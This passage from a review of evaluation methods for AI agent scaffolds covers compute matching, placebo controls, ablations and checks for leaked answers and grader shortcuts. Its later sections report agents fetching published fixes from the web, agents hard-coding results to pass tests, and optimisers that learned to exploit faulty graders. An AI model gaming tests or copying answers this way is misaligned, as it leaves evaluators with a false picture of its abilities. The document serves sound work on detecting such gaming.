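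Two configurations can use equal compute during prompt search but unequal compute when tested. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) compared a team of planner, executor and critic with a lone executor. They allowed each side the same number of model calls to search for good prompts, then tested both on 134 simulated household tasks. The team solved 76.9% and the single agent 75.4%, but the team made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent 18.0. Their results differed on only 16 tasks, which implies a 95% interval for the difference in success rate from roughly 4 points behind to 7 ahead for the team, so a useful gain is still possible. All the agents used the same 7-billion-parameter model. Dylan and colleagues report search calls, calls per task and tokens separately, so readers can apply whichever measure of compute they prefer.

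Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared a single agent with a team of agents in conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. In their pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Matching total tokens would mostly have counted the team's rereading of its prompts, so they capped written tokens instead, basing the cap on the single agent's use. Across 12 pairings of a model with a type of customer service, the team scored 28 points lower on average (95% interval 12 to 44). In the two pairings where they also tried removing the cap, the team at best matched the single agent's score and used 5.5 times the single agent's median number of tokens.

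Part of that large deficit probably comes from how the team was built. Its planner never saw the descriptions of the tools that another agent operated, and about three-quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi had registered a fix for this but did not run it on the full set. The result also depended on which model simulated the customer. In one pairing where the two sides had tied, a different customer model gave the team a 10-point lead. The study is good evidence against this team but weaker evidence against customer service teams in general.

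### When several agents still help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) reports the clearest gain at a roughly equal budget. The study tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks and gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of total iterations. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63.1% and a single agent 34.9%, a relative gain of 81%. On a planning task based on Minecraft, the single agent scored 56.8%, and every kind of team did worse, with scores between 17.0% and 34.6%.

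Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to the structure of the tasks. Agents can search company filings and news separately and then combine what they find. A crafting plan is a short sequence of dependent steps, and dividing it among agents uses up the budget on messages. This explanation is plausible, but equal iterations do not guarantee equal tokens, so some of the financial gain may still come from extra compute.

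Their data also suggested that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. In the published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, they call this threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. They report that it was right in 94% of validation cases, though there were only 16 cases, with 20 tasks in each. Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service, where it predicted that a team would help in two pairings, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent.

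A team of agents can also do better than a single agent when the context is confusing. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the words in the context with random ones, the single agent led. At 70%, the sequential team was clearly better, perhaps because working in steps filters out some of the random words. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead.

Design also matters. Jwalapuram and colleagues built a team of agents by hand for problems about investors' trades, with one agent to extract prices and another to calculate. It did better than the automatically designed teams at lower cost. With every model except the weakest, it also gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than the vote. But ordinary program code distributed the work and made the final comparison, so some of the advantage may come from the code. A stricter test would give the single agent the same code. Sajjadi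 Mohammadabadi similarly argues that external checkers should be available to both sides.

### Score-against-compute curves

A comparison at a single budget can mislead because the order of two configurations may change at another budget, as it did between 100 and 500 tokens in Tran and Kiela's study. A score-against-compute curve shows the results across a range of budgets. To draw one, a tester records how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. The curve's height at any budget is the share of runs that succeeded within that budget. Suppose that three of five runs succeed, after 0.2 million, 0.8 million and 3 million tokens. The curve is at 20% for a budget of 0.5 million, 40% for 1 million and 60% for 10 million.

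McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI drew such curves in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Their main experiment ran six models, from Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks in one simple scaffold. They allowed up to 30 million tokens and 999 submissions per run, and summarised older context when the whole grew too long. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each submission was correct. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget from the usual published level to the level they tested. It also compares one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget.

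| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Gain, points | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
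| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

(HealthBench, on medical questions, gives partial credit. Its last two columns count a run as a success if its best answer beat the median score.)

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if its slope at the end of the tested range is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. On Terminal-Bench, all six models' curves were still steeper than that at 10 million tokens, so the ceiling is unknown. The scaffold can also cause a flat curve. On HealthBench, longer runs added almost nothing to scores, while ten separate runs added 28 points.

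These curves help a reader judge a claimed gain. Suppose an enhanced configuration leads the base one by 5 points on SWE-bench Pro but uses 30 million tokens per task, while the base uses 16 million. Letting a plain agent run longer would probably close little of that gap, judging by the 0.3 points in the table. On Humanity's Last Exam, a similar lead over a base configuration limited to 64,000 tokens would mean very little. The best check is to draw both configurations' curves on the same tasks, because the slope depends on the model and the scaffold.

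The curves overstate success for some uses because a run counts as solved if any of its submissions was correct, and the ten-run figures require only one successful run in ten. A vote would require the right answer to be the most common one. People can pick out the correct answer if they have a reliable test, as in much programming work, but they usually can't when asking a medical question. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

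Splitting the compute budget across several attempts is also less useful for newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run than with ten shorter ones. A tester who always matches compute with repeated short attempts may therefore make a recent model's baseline too weak. It seems best to try both one long run and several shorter ones on tasks outside the test, then use whichever does better.

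### When more effort lowers the score

More compute doesn't always improve accuracy. Mühlbacher (2026), in *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy*, ran four models at different effort settings on more than 150 web-research tasks.

| Model | Score, low effort | Score, high effort | Cost per task, low and high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 54.8% | $0.31 and $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 55.0% | $0.24 and $0.55 |
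| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | $0.05 and $0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | $0.25 and $0.39 |

Mühlbacher suggests that models with a larger budget second-guess good findings and pursue marginal sources. But the scores have no error bars, and with so few tasks, a 2-point difference could easily be chance. The test also comes from FutureSearch, which sells research agents and uses low-effort settings by default. The increase in cost is much better established than any loss of accuracy.

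The evidence does not show that current models lose accuracy at higher effort. The newest model Mühlbacher tested, from February 2026, was the only one that became more accurate at higher effort, and McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally made better use of large budgets. Both sets of models are now several releases old. Anyone comparing effort settings on a model from late 2026 should measure the effect on that model rather than assume that higher effort helps or hurts.

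A higher-effort configuration can appear less accurate because a token limit stops it before it finishes. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) compared effort settings of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on science and general-knowledge questions. They stopped the high-effort run at the length where the low- or medium-effort run had finished, and recorded the answer it favoured then. At that length, the lower settings were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. Their advantage at a limit of 512 tokens came mostly from finishing sooner, since the differences were smaller and mixed when both runs were unfinished. High effort could reach a higher final accuracy if allowed to finish.

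A tight limit can therefore make longer reasoning look harmful when the model merely reached the limit before finishing. The loss still matters to a user with the same deadline. To help researchers judge the quality of the additional reasoning, Carlon and colleagues recommend reporting correct answers given before the deadline separately from the answers of runs that were stopped.

### Buying a whole system

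One objection to matching compute is that people use whole systems, and a buyer may gladly pay for more tokens if a team of agents solves more tasks. For that decision, the tokens are part of the effect, as Zhang holds, and the right test is to compare the two systems at their normal settings and report the cost of each.

Equal-compute tests instead measure whether the added structure uses the budget better than something simpler would, which buyers often also need to know. Suppose the base configuration solves 60% of tasks at $0.40 per attempt, and a team of agents solves 70% at $2.00. The improvement costs $16 per additional solved task, which may be good value. But the same $2.00 would also pay for five base attempts and a vote. If the vote solves 74%, the team is still an improvement on the buyer's current base configuration, but voting would solve more tasks for the same money.

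The simpler alternative isn't always available. Five code changes rarely match exactly, so a script can't count votes among them. For free-form answers, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests that the reference should include one further model call that reads all the samples and selects or combines them. An agent that alters a customer's booking can't make five attempts and keep the best. Parallel agents may also finish in an hour what one agent would need a day to do, and a comparison matched only on tokens would miss that benefit.

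Safety evaluators often have good reason not to equalise budgets. McFadyen and colleagues want to know what a well-resourced user could achieve, and the upper end of a curve of performance against budget shows that better than any matched comparison. The lower end matters for misuse by people with little money. If a multi-agent scaffold reaches a dangerous capability at twenty times the base cost, anyone who can afford that can reach it, whether the scaffold or the extra compute is responsible. A matched comparison then shows whether the base model would also have reached it with the same budget. If so, restricting access to the scaffold would give little protection.

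## Testing whether the enhancement's content does the work

An enhanced configuration can beat the base configuration at equal compute for reasons other than the one its makers give. Extra text, a different answer format or a second attempt may be enough to raise the score, as in the earlier example of the error checklist.

*Code-Guided Reasoning for Small Language Models* (2026), in which small models answer questions with the help of generated programs, acknowledges that its gains could have many such explanations. To attribute the gains to the programs, it would need to compare them with a vote over plain attempts, ordinary written reasoning, repeated calls without code, and direct answers from the model that wrote the programs.

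Even meaningless text can improve a model's accuracy. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer competition mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. Adding filler to the prompt, such as a row of numbers, raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. But the effect isn't general. *Think Fast* (2026) tested up to 1,000 filler tokens across many benchmarks and found practically no effect, although repeating the question moderately helped GPT-5.4 and the Opus models. Filler probably helps less when an agent can reason at length.

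The usual way to separate these causes is to test a placebo scaffold, which has the same form and length as the real one but lacks the content said to help.

### Five versions of a hint

In *Beyond Direct Gains*, He, Dai and colleagues propose a design for testing concept hints, which give a model an idea to use on a problem. The model attempts each problem under five conditions: with no scaffold, with a block that has only a hint's format, with a helpful concept, with a misleading concept, and with a wrong fact. Researchers can use each comparison between conditions to answer a different question.

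| Difference in score | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Helpful minus no scaffold | The whole effect of adding the hint |
| Format only minus no scaffold | The effect of having a hint-shaped block in the prompt |
| Helpful minus format only | The effect of the concept, given the block |
| Misleading minus format only | The effect of a plausible concept that doesn't apply |
| Wrong fact minus format only | The effect of false information |

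Suppose a model scores 60% with no scaffold, 63% with format only (an empty hint block), 64% with the helpful concept, 61% with the misleading one and 58% with the wrong fact. The helpful hint raises the score by 4 points, but 3 of them come from the block and only 1 from the concept. The two bad hints lower the score relative to the empty block, so the model uses what the hints contain. If all four versions of the block had scored 64%, their content would appear not to matter.

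He and colleagues tested 2,000 undergraduate mathematics problems in three randomised versions each, which let them check whether a gain held across versions. By that measure, helpful concepts beat the format-only control in most of the nine settings, but the average gain was only 1.22 points. They don't attribute the gain purely to meaning, which seems right because a real concept also differs from the control's empty block in wording and detail.

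### A coding skill and its headings

A scaffold's form can account for a much larger gain. In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, İşcan (2026) preregistered a test of a skill that prompts a model to treat its program as a scientific conjecture and try to refute it, following the philosopher Karl Popper. A very small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, wrote eight programs for each of 164 problems, and a problem counted as solved if any of the eight passed the tests.

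| Prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No skill | 34.8% |
| Full skill | 56.7% |
| The skill's headings, with no instructions under them | 56.7% |
| Placebo of the same length, with ordinary programming advice | 54.3% |

The skill appears to add 22 points, but a placebo containing only its headings did just as well. The 95% interval for the full skill against the placebo runs from 4.3 points behind to 9.2 ahead, so the content could still be useful. İşcan also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it scored between 95.1% and 96.9% with all four prompts, which left little room for a gain.

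Running the programs was essential. When a judge model graded the outputs instead, average scores rose from 4.6 out of 20 without the skill to 14.4 with the full skill. But the judge also gave 10 points to an output that contained the skill's labels and no code.

*Form, Not Content?*, a later paper by İşcan (2026), requires an enhancement to beat the base configuration and then its placebo. The paper tests whether small models benefit from information about their earlier errors when they retry. With four attempts at each of 40 difficult tasks, the models passed the public tests on 10 tasks with the error information and on 12 with a placebo of the same form. The enhancement therefore does not beat its placebo, although İşcan notes that this does not show the error information and the placebo to be equivalent.

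### Revising a draft or solving the problem again

Many scaffolds have one model review a draft and improve it. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, investigated why this raises scores, using pairs in which a weaker model wrote the draft and a stronger one reviewed it. They compared four conditions:

- Draft: the weaker model answers alone.
- Revision: the stronger model receives the question and the draft, and must improve the answer.
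- Reviewer alone: the stronger model receives only the question.
- Empty draft: the stronger model receives the revision prompt, but with a placeholder instead of the draft.

The placeholder for a multiple-choice question was two generic reasons and an arbitrary letter. For code, it was a valid program outline that did nothing. The gain from revision then splits into three parts:

revision − draft = (reviewer alone − draft) + (empty draft − reviewer alone) + (revision − empty draft)

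The first bracket is the effect of re-solving the problem with a stronger model, the second is the effect of the scaffold's form, and the third is the effect of the draft's content. In the table, GPT-5-mini reviews Gemini Flash Lite in pair 1, and Gemini Flash reviews GPT-4o-mini in pair 2. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and the other two benchmarks are multiple choice here.

| Benchmark and pair | Draft | Revision | Re-solving | Form | Content |
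|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, pair 1 | 61.6% | 79.3% | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond, pair 2 | 33.3% | 87.4% | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, pair 1 | 12.6% | 20.2% | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, pair 2 | 11.3% | 37.5% | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 1 | 50.6% | 83.9% | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 2 | 28.5% | 78.1% | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |

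On the multiple-choice questions, nearly all of the gain came from the stronger model solving the problem itself, and no effect of form or content was statistically significant. Someone who already has the stronger model would gain little or nothing by showing it the weaker one's draft. In pair 2 on GPQA-Diamond, for instance, the stronger model scored 89.9% alone and 87.4% with the draft.

On code, form contributed most, and the weaker model's drafts did significant harm. For pair 1, the harm grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones. Ning and colleagues suggest that a strong model can easily discard a bad argument for answer B, but tends to edit a flawed program rather than start again.

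Gemini Flash's score rose from 43.1% to 86.0% when it was given an empty outline. The function name in the outline was not responsible, because the model scored 85.1% with a generic outline that omitted it. Ning and colleagues think the outline leads the model to complete a whole submission, including the parts that read input and write output. If so, some of the gain may come from giving the scorer a usable answer rather than from better problem-solving. The request also changed from writing a solution to reviewing one, so a run with the review wording but no outline would show which change mattered.

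A scaffold can lower scores even when its content is useful. When the models swapped roles, the stronger model's drafts helped the weaker reviewer. On GPQA-Diamond, their content added 14.6 points in pair 1 and 26.8 in pair 2. But the revised answers still scored 5.1 and 32.3 points lower than the drafts, because the weaker reviewers changed many correct answers to wrong ones.

### Messages about the wrong question

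Debate is supposed to help through what the agents tell one another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, whose PACE framework covers matching compute, also built a placebo for these messages. The agents debated as usual, but software replaced each message from another agent with an answer to a different question, cut or repeated to match the original message's character count.

On MMLU-Pro, the placebo scored 55.0%, 1.7 points below the real debate, and used almost the same number of tokens. The gap is about four questions out of 250, so relevant messages had little apparent advantage over irrelevant ones.

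On the task with divided evidence, the placebo beat the real debate. Judging by the logs, the agents seem to have paid attention to one another. The evidence that every agent saw favoured a wrong candidate, and 79% of first answers named that candidate. When all four of its peers agreed on the wrong candidate, an agent abandoned it 4% of the time in the real debate and 63% of the time under the placebo. The real messages kept agents on the wrong answer, while the placebo's irrelevant messages moved them off it and left the score close to chance.

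If a debate does worse than a placebo, its content may have a strong but harmful effect. Doing better supports the claim that relevant content helps, although the placebo's irrelevant messages could also have confused the agents. It doesn't show that the debate is better than a vote with the same budget.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi treats the result on divided evidence as descriptive because this placebo was imperfect. It used 48% more tokens than the real debate, and a message about another question could still favour one of the candidates because every question used the same four names.

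### What makes a placebo fair

A placebo should match the real scaffold in length, layout, tools, number of model calls and position in the prompt. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler improved answers only when it came between the question and the answer. Length can also matter. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that repeat a tool call just after seeing it fail. The effect it attributed to the error message's meaning fell from 2.84 to 2.43 nats, a unit of log-probability, when the neutral comparison message was as long as the error message.

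A placebo also shouldn't lower performance, or the real scaffold will look good by comparison. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), filler made of animal or fruit names cut a model's accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to nearly zero. With the animal names, the model stopped giving the short answers the task required. A placebo that scores far below the base configuration is a poor control, and a run with no scaffold exposes this problem.

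A placebo can also have the opposite fault of helping. The placebo in İşcan's skill study gave sensible programming advice, so the study compared Popper's method with ordinary advice rather than with no advice. Ning and colleagues chose not to use real answers to other questions as a placebo because these might carry useful information. Mismatched messages like Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's have the advantage of looking more like the real ones. Since each kind has a weakness, it seems best to run both an empty placebo and a mismatched one, as İşcan did in the study of retries.

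The tester should also confirm that the whole scaffold reaches the model. İşcan found that one way of running the small model cut prompts off at 2,048 tokens without warning. The full skill was about 4,900 tokens long, so a comparison run that way would have tested only part of it.

### Removing one part at a time

When a scaffold has several parts, the usual test is an ablation, in which the tester removes one part and reruns the evaluation with everything else fixed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that the drop in score measures the part's contribution only within that configuration.

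An ablation is more informative if it also checks whether removing a part leads to more of the errors that part should prevent. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) defined these errors in advance for an agent that works on simulated science tasks. Without its memory, the agent kept repeating observations whose results it already knew in 48 of 241 tasks, compared with 14 for the full system. Each ablated version ran only once, but the increase in the expected error is better evidence of how the memory helps than a lower score alone would be.

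Ablations often can't rank an enhancement's components by importance. Removing any one of four components from *YouRA* (2026), a system for automated research, significantly reduced its quality. But with 30 matched results for each removal, no difference between the four drops came close to statistical significance.

A more serious problem arises when parts depend on one another. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that translates theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. The agent could have three tools: error messages from Lean's compiler, a search for definitions, and drafts from a specialised translation model. The study was a factorial test, running all eight combinations of tools on 400 theorems. With no tools, 19.75% of translations were faithful to the original, and with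 all three, 60.5% were.

| Tool | Gain when added alone | Loss when removed from the full set | Average effect over all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler messages | 41.5 points | 24.5 points | 32.3 points |
| Search | 13.25 points | 1.75 points | 6.8 points |
| Drafts | 4.75 points | −1.5 points | 0.9 points |

The three tools together added 40.75 points. The gains from adding each tool alone sum to 59.5, and the losses from removing each sum to 24.75, so neither method divides the total correctly. Search and compiler messages can both reveal that the agent has used a name that doesn't exist, so their benefits overlap. A team that only removed tools would conclude that search is nearly useless, although it is valuable without the compiler. Even with the compiler, search cut the number of compiler runs by more than a quarter.

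One flaw in the comparison is that the configuration without tools made a single attempt instead of running in a loop, so the gains in the first column may include a benefit from the loop itself. The instructions were otherwise well controlled, because only the tool descriptions changed. Gringras, by contrast, could not separate the effects of a scaffold's call arrangement from those of its internal prompt wording.

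Some parts may also help only in combination. Suppose a base configuration solves 50% of tasks, adding either of two parts alone leaves it at 50%, and adding both raises it to 60%. Testing each part alone would show no benefit. Removing either part from the full configuration would lower the score by 10 points, so adding up the two losses would give 20 points, twice the actual gain.

A full factorial test reveals both patterns, but the number of configurations grows quickly with the number of parts. It needs 8 configurations for three parts and 64 for six, while removing one part at a time needs 4 and 7. The extra runs also make the estimates more precise, because every run contributes to the estimated average effect of every part.

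*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) halved the number of runs by testing a selected 8 of the 16 combinations of four parts. This design keeps the average effect of each part separate from the effects of pairs. But it mixes the effects of different pairs together, so it can't always show which pair is responsible for an interaction.

A factorial test is worth running when someone will use the result to decide which parts to keep, and either the parts seem to do overlapping jobs or one needs another's output. In other cases, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, making one change at a time is usually enough to find the first unsupported claim. If only two parts look related, the tester can run the four combinations of that pair and leave the rest of the scaffold unchanged.

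## Checking for access to answers and for grader shortcuts

A placebo test can show that an enhancement's content raises the score, but that content may be the answer to the test question. An enhanced configuration has more ways to get at answers than a base one. A web tool can find a published solution, and demonstrations (worked examples in the prompt) may include tasks from the test. A scaffold tuned over many scored attempts may also have adapted to whatever the grader rewards, which isn't always correct work. Like other biases, these false gains don't shrink with more tasks or reruns.

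### Fetching the published fix

The original fix for a SWE-bench task is usually public on GitHub. Liu and Han let agents use the web in early runs, then searched the agents' tool calls for signs of the fix, such as a GitHub search for it, the patch itself, the changes in a pull request, or the repaired file. Agents running DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix in 312 of 439 attempts, or 71%. In 152 of these they cited the task's own issue or pull-request number, and in 310 they then edited a file. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts, so a tester who checked only Claude would have seen almost no problem.

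Among the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. If fetching the fix caused that whole 25-point difference, it added about 18 points to the overall pass rate (0.71 × 25, where 0.71 is the share of attempts that fetched the fix and matches the 71% pass rate by coincidence). This estimate is rough because the agents chose when to look up the fix and may have done so on different kinds of tasks.

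Liu and Han discarded every pass rate from the web-enabled runs. Dropping only the 312 attempts would have biased the sample by leaving only tasks where the agent had not looked for the fix or had not found it. They also enforced the offline rule through the network, so it no longer depended on the agent following an instruction in the prompt. While an agent worked, it could reach only the model and a local copy of common software packages.

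The tests for eight tasks call a public web service, which the network block would cut off, so Liu and Han dropped those tasks. The OpenCode scaffold downloads its search program the first time it needs it, which fails offline, so they installed the program beforehand. Otherwise the block would have handicapped OpenCode while removing the leak.

### Demonstrations that contained test tasks

Tau-bench's official code includes a scaffold called Few Shot, which gives the model demonstrations of how to handle customers. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran it on the benchmark's airline tasks for a public leaderboard. After finishing the runs, they used a language model to search the logs and found that the demonstrations included test tasks. They excluded the scaffold from their analysis. The leaderboard's page, *TAU-bench Airline*, records that the scaffold's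 results were removed on 8 December 2025 for the same reason. Because the fault was in the official code, anyone who used the scaffold as supplied could have had the same leak.

The scores alone would not have exposed the fault in the Few Shot scaffold. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, compares the withdrawn Few Shot results with those of Tool Calling, a scaffold without this fault, on 41 airline tasks. GPT-4.1 scored 51% with Few Shot and 29% with Tool Calling, which looks suspicious, but DeepSeek V3 scored 22% with Few Shot and 38% with Tool Calling. Few Shot was ahead for five of the nine models that ran in both scaffolds, and averaged about 2 points higher across all nine.

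These differences show that an unremarkable score is poor evidence that a scaffold is free of leaks. They don't measure the effect of the leak, since the scaffolds differ in other ways and nobody knows how Few Shot would have done with clean demonstrations. Comparing the text of demonstrations, skills and stored memories with the test tasks before the run takes little effort and is much more reliable than judging by the score.

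### One sentence that reproduced the gain

Graders can also reward something other than the intended work. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that an agent built to exploit graders got perfect or nearly perfect scores on six benchmarks without solving a task. Because the agent was designed to do this, the result is little evidence of how often ordinary agents exploit graders. But Kapoor and colleagues found ordinary agents hard-coding plausible results to pass the tests on two science benchmarks.

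A scaffold can exploit a grader without anyone intending it. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that improve agents automatically. A model proposes changes to a prompt, a skill, a memory or the scaffold's code, and software scores the results and typically keeps the changes that score higher. Most of the paper is about how reliable noisy scores are for choosing and ranking these changes, but it also audits large reported gains, some between 10 and 40 points.

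The audit covered 12 benchmarks and three models: GPT-5.4 nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. On three benchmarks, Zeng and colleagues ran the methods themselves and used the resulting gains. On the other nine, they measured how much the three models gained from prompts or skills released by the methods' developers.

They looked for the source of each gain as follows:

1. A language model went through the improved prompts and skills, one instruction at a time, and flagged any instruction that could explain the gain.
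2. The researchers checked each flagged instruction by hand against the benchmark's grading.
3. They wrote the instruction that seemed most responsible as a single rule, before testing it, and did not revise it afterwards.
4. They added the rule to the base configuration and changed nothing else.

The one rule reproduced a median of 90% of the gain across the 27 model-benchmark pairs with a reported gain above 3 points. For SpreadsheetBench, where agents edit spreadsheets, the rule was to write computed values into cells instead of formulas. The grader read formula cells without calculating them, so it treated them as empty. GPT-5.4 nano scored 33.5% as supplied, 64.6% with the full set of improvements and 62.5% with the rule alone.

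The gains can be real despite the 90% figure. On PUPA, which tests whether an agent keeps users' private details out of requests to an outside service, a rule against copying those details produced roughly the whole gain. Zeng and colleagues found no fault in that benchmark's grading, and users would want the agent to follow the rule, so a single added sentence can be a real improvement. They wrote the rules after inspecting the improved prompts, so the test shows that one rule was enough but doesn't show that the rest of the text was useless.

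### What happened when the grading was repaired

To find out which gains were real, Zeng and colleagues repaired the evaluation on the eight benchmarks where they had found a shortcut, and scored the base and improved configurations again. "Repaired" meant one of several things, depending on the fault:

- For SpreadsheetBench, they calculated the formulas before comparing cells, as the official evaluation does.
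- For OfficeQA, which asks about US Treasury documents, they restored an official instruction to answer with a bare value. The version released with one of the methods had dropped it.
- For two mathematics benchmarks, they accepted mathematically equivalent answers in other formats.
- For three question-answering benchmarks, they graded by meaning. An answer counted if it matched the reference exactly, or if two language models, shown only the question, the reference and the answer, both accepted it.
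- For LiveMathematicianBench, a multiple-choice test, they scored only the questions without a particular giveaway option.

Across the 22 pairings of a model with a repaired benchmark, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna show how this happened.

| Benchmark | Fault in the original evaluation | Reported gain, points | Gain from one rule, points | Gain after repair, points |
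|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Formulas counted as empty | 38.4 | 39.9 | 5.9 |
| AIME 2025 | Only a bare integer counted | 39.5 | 57.8 | 2.5 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | One option was right whenever it appeared | 36.8 | 9.7 | −1.2 |
| OfficeQA | Instruction on format missing | 21.1 | 21.4 | −0.1 |
| DocVQA | Near-exact wording required | 14.1 | 15.5 | −0.7 |
| SearchQA | Exact wording required | 9.1 | 6.4 | −0.1 |
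| HotpotQA | Exact wording required | 6.7 | 12.6 | 5.5 |
| LiveBench-Math | Particular formats required | 3.9 | not tested | 0.2 |

Most of the gains shrank because the base score rose. On AIME, a mathematics competition, Luna's base configuration scored 11.5% under the original grading and 80.3% after the repair. It had solved most of the problems, but the grader couldn't parse its answers.

LiveMathematicianBench had a different fault. In 85 of its 177 released questions, one option says that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. The option saying this is the right answer every time, so a model can get those questions right without reading the mathematics. The single rule worked poorly here because the models often ignored it. Luna chose the giveaway option on 27% of the questions containing it when given the rule, and on 92% when given the full skill, which explained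 the advice and repeated it. The automatic method had found both the shortcut and a wording that led the model to use it.

Some gains remained after the repair. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several articles, they were 5.5 to 7.6 points, and Zeng and colleagues traced them to better retrieval of the right articles. The remaining gain of about 6 points on SpreadsheetBench is less convincing, because the program that calculated the formulas didn't support some spreadsheet functions, so writing plain values still had an advantage. On DocVQA, the repaired base scores were 88% to 94%, which left little room to show a gain.

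Without the shortcuts, the methods might have found real improvements, so Zeng and colleagues reran some of the methods with the repaired grading from the start. On OfficeQA and SpreadsheetBench, methods that change only text gained at most 1.9 points, except for one gain of 5.8 points from avoiding the unsupported functions.

Methods that rewrite the scaffold's code did much better on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, where two of them gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models. Nobody had found a shortcut in that grader. But the original agent kept only its last two steps in memory, and one run that changed only that limit gained 29 points. The gains are real, but they are better evidence of a weak base configuration than of sophisticated scaffold design.

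### Five checks, in order

The checks below start with leaked answers and then turn to the grader.

**Rerunning both configurations offline** measures how much of the enhanced configuration's lead depends on web access. If it leads by 15 points with access and by 3 without, the difference is 12 points. The rerun can't show whether the agent used the web to read documentation or to copy the solution.

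A tester can check whether a configuration had access to the answer by searching its logs for distinctive lines from the reference solution, the task's issue number and the names of sites that host the benchmark. The search should cover tool outputs as well as commands, because an ordinary web search can return a page containing the answer. The tester should count the matches in both configurations' logs and read a sample of them.

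A match can be misleading if the grader writes to the same log as the agent. Liu found that 68% of 2,334 public tau-bench records contained actions that the grader had added while checking the result. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record contained the complete reference solution. Searching those records would have wrongly suggested that the agent had obtained the answers.

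**Tests should include tasks newer than the model**, because it may have seen solutions to older ones in training. Both configurations use the same model, so this doesn't automatically favour either one, but longer reasoning or extra attempts may help the model recall those solutions. Comparing the gain on tasks from before and after the end of the training data can reveal this. If the gain is 12 points on old tasks and 2 on new ones, recall is a plausible explanation, although the new tasks may also be harder. The network block should stay in place, since a fix published after training could still be found on the web.

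Another option is to generate fresh tasks. The benchmark in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* creates its data from a random seed. This makes a model less likely to have memorised the exact answers, though it could still have learned the general pattern.

The tester can often regrade saved answers from both configurations by meaning, without rerunning any agent. Testing the grader with deliberately bad submissions is also worthwhile. The original scorer in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* gave 0.987 to both a correct set of records and an invented set with a consistent summary, and it gave 0.648 to an empty file with a tidy log. Comparing the submitted records with the true ones fixed this, and the invented set then scored zero.

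It is also worth checking that the grader scored every attempt. On the tau-bench leaderboard, a general-purpose scaffold trailed Tool Calling by 13 points on the 41 tasks. Liu found that the grader had scored only 51% of the general scaffold's attempts, compared with 98% for Tool Calling, because the general scaffold often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger grading. The leaderboard counted the ungraded attempts as failures. When Liu graded them, the general scaffold's score rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed. Most of the increase came from tasks that required no change to the database. The benchmark passes an agent on these tasks even if it achieves nothing, so the tie is weak evidence that the two scaffolds are equally capable.

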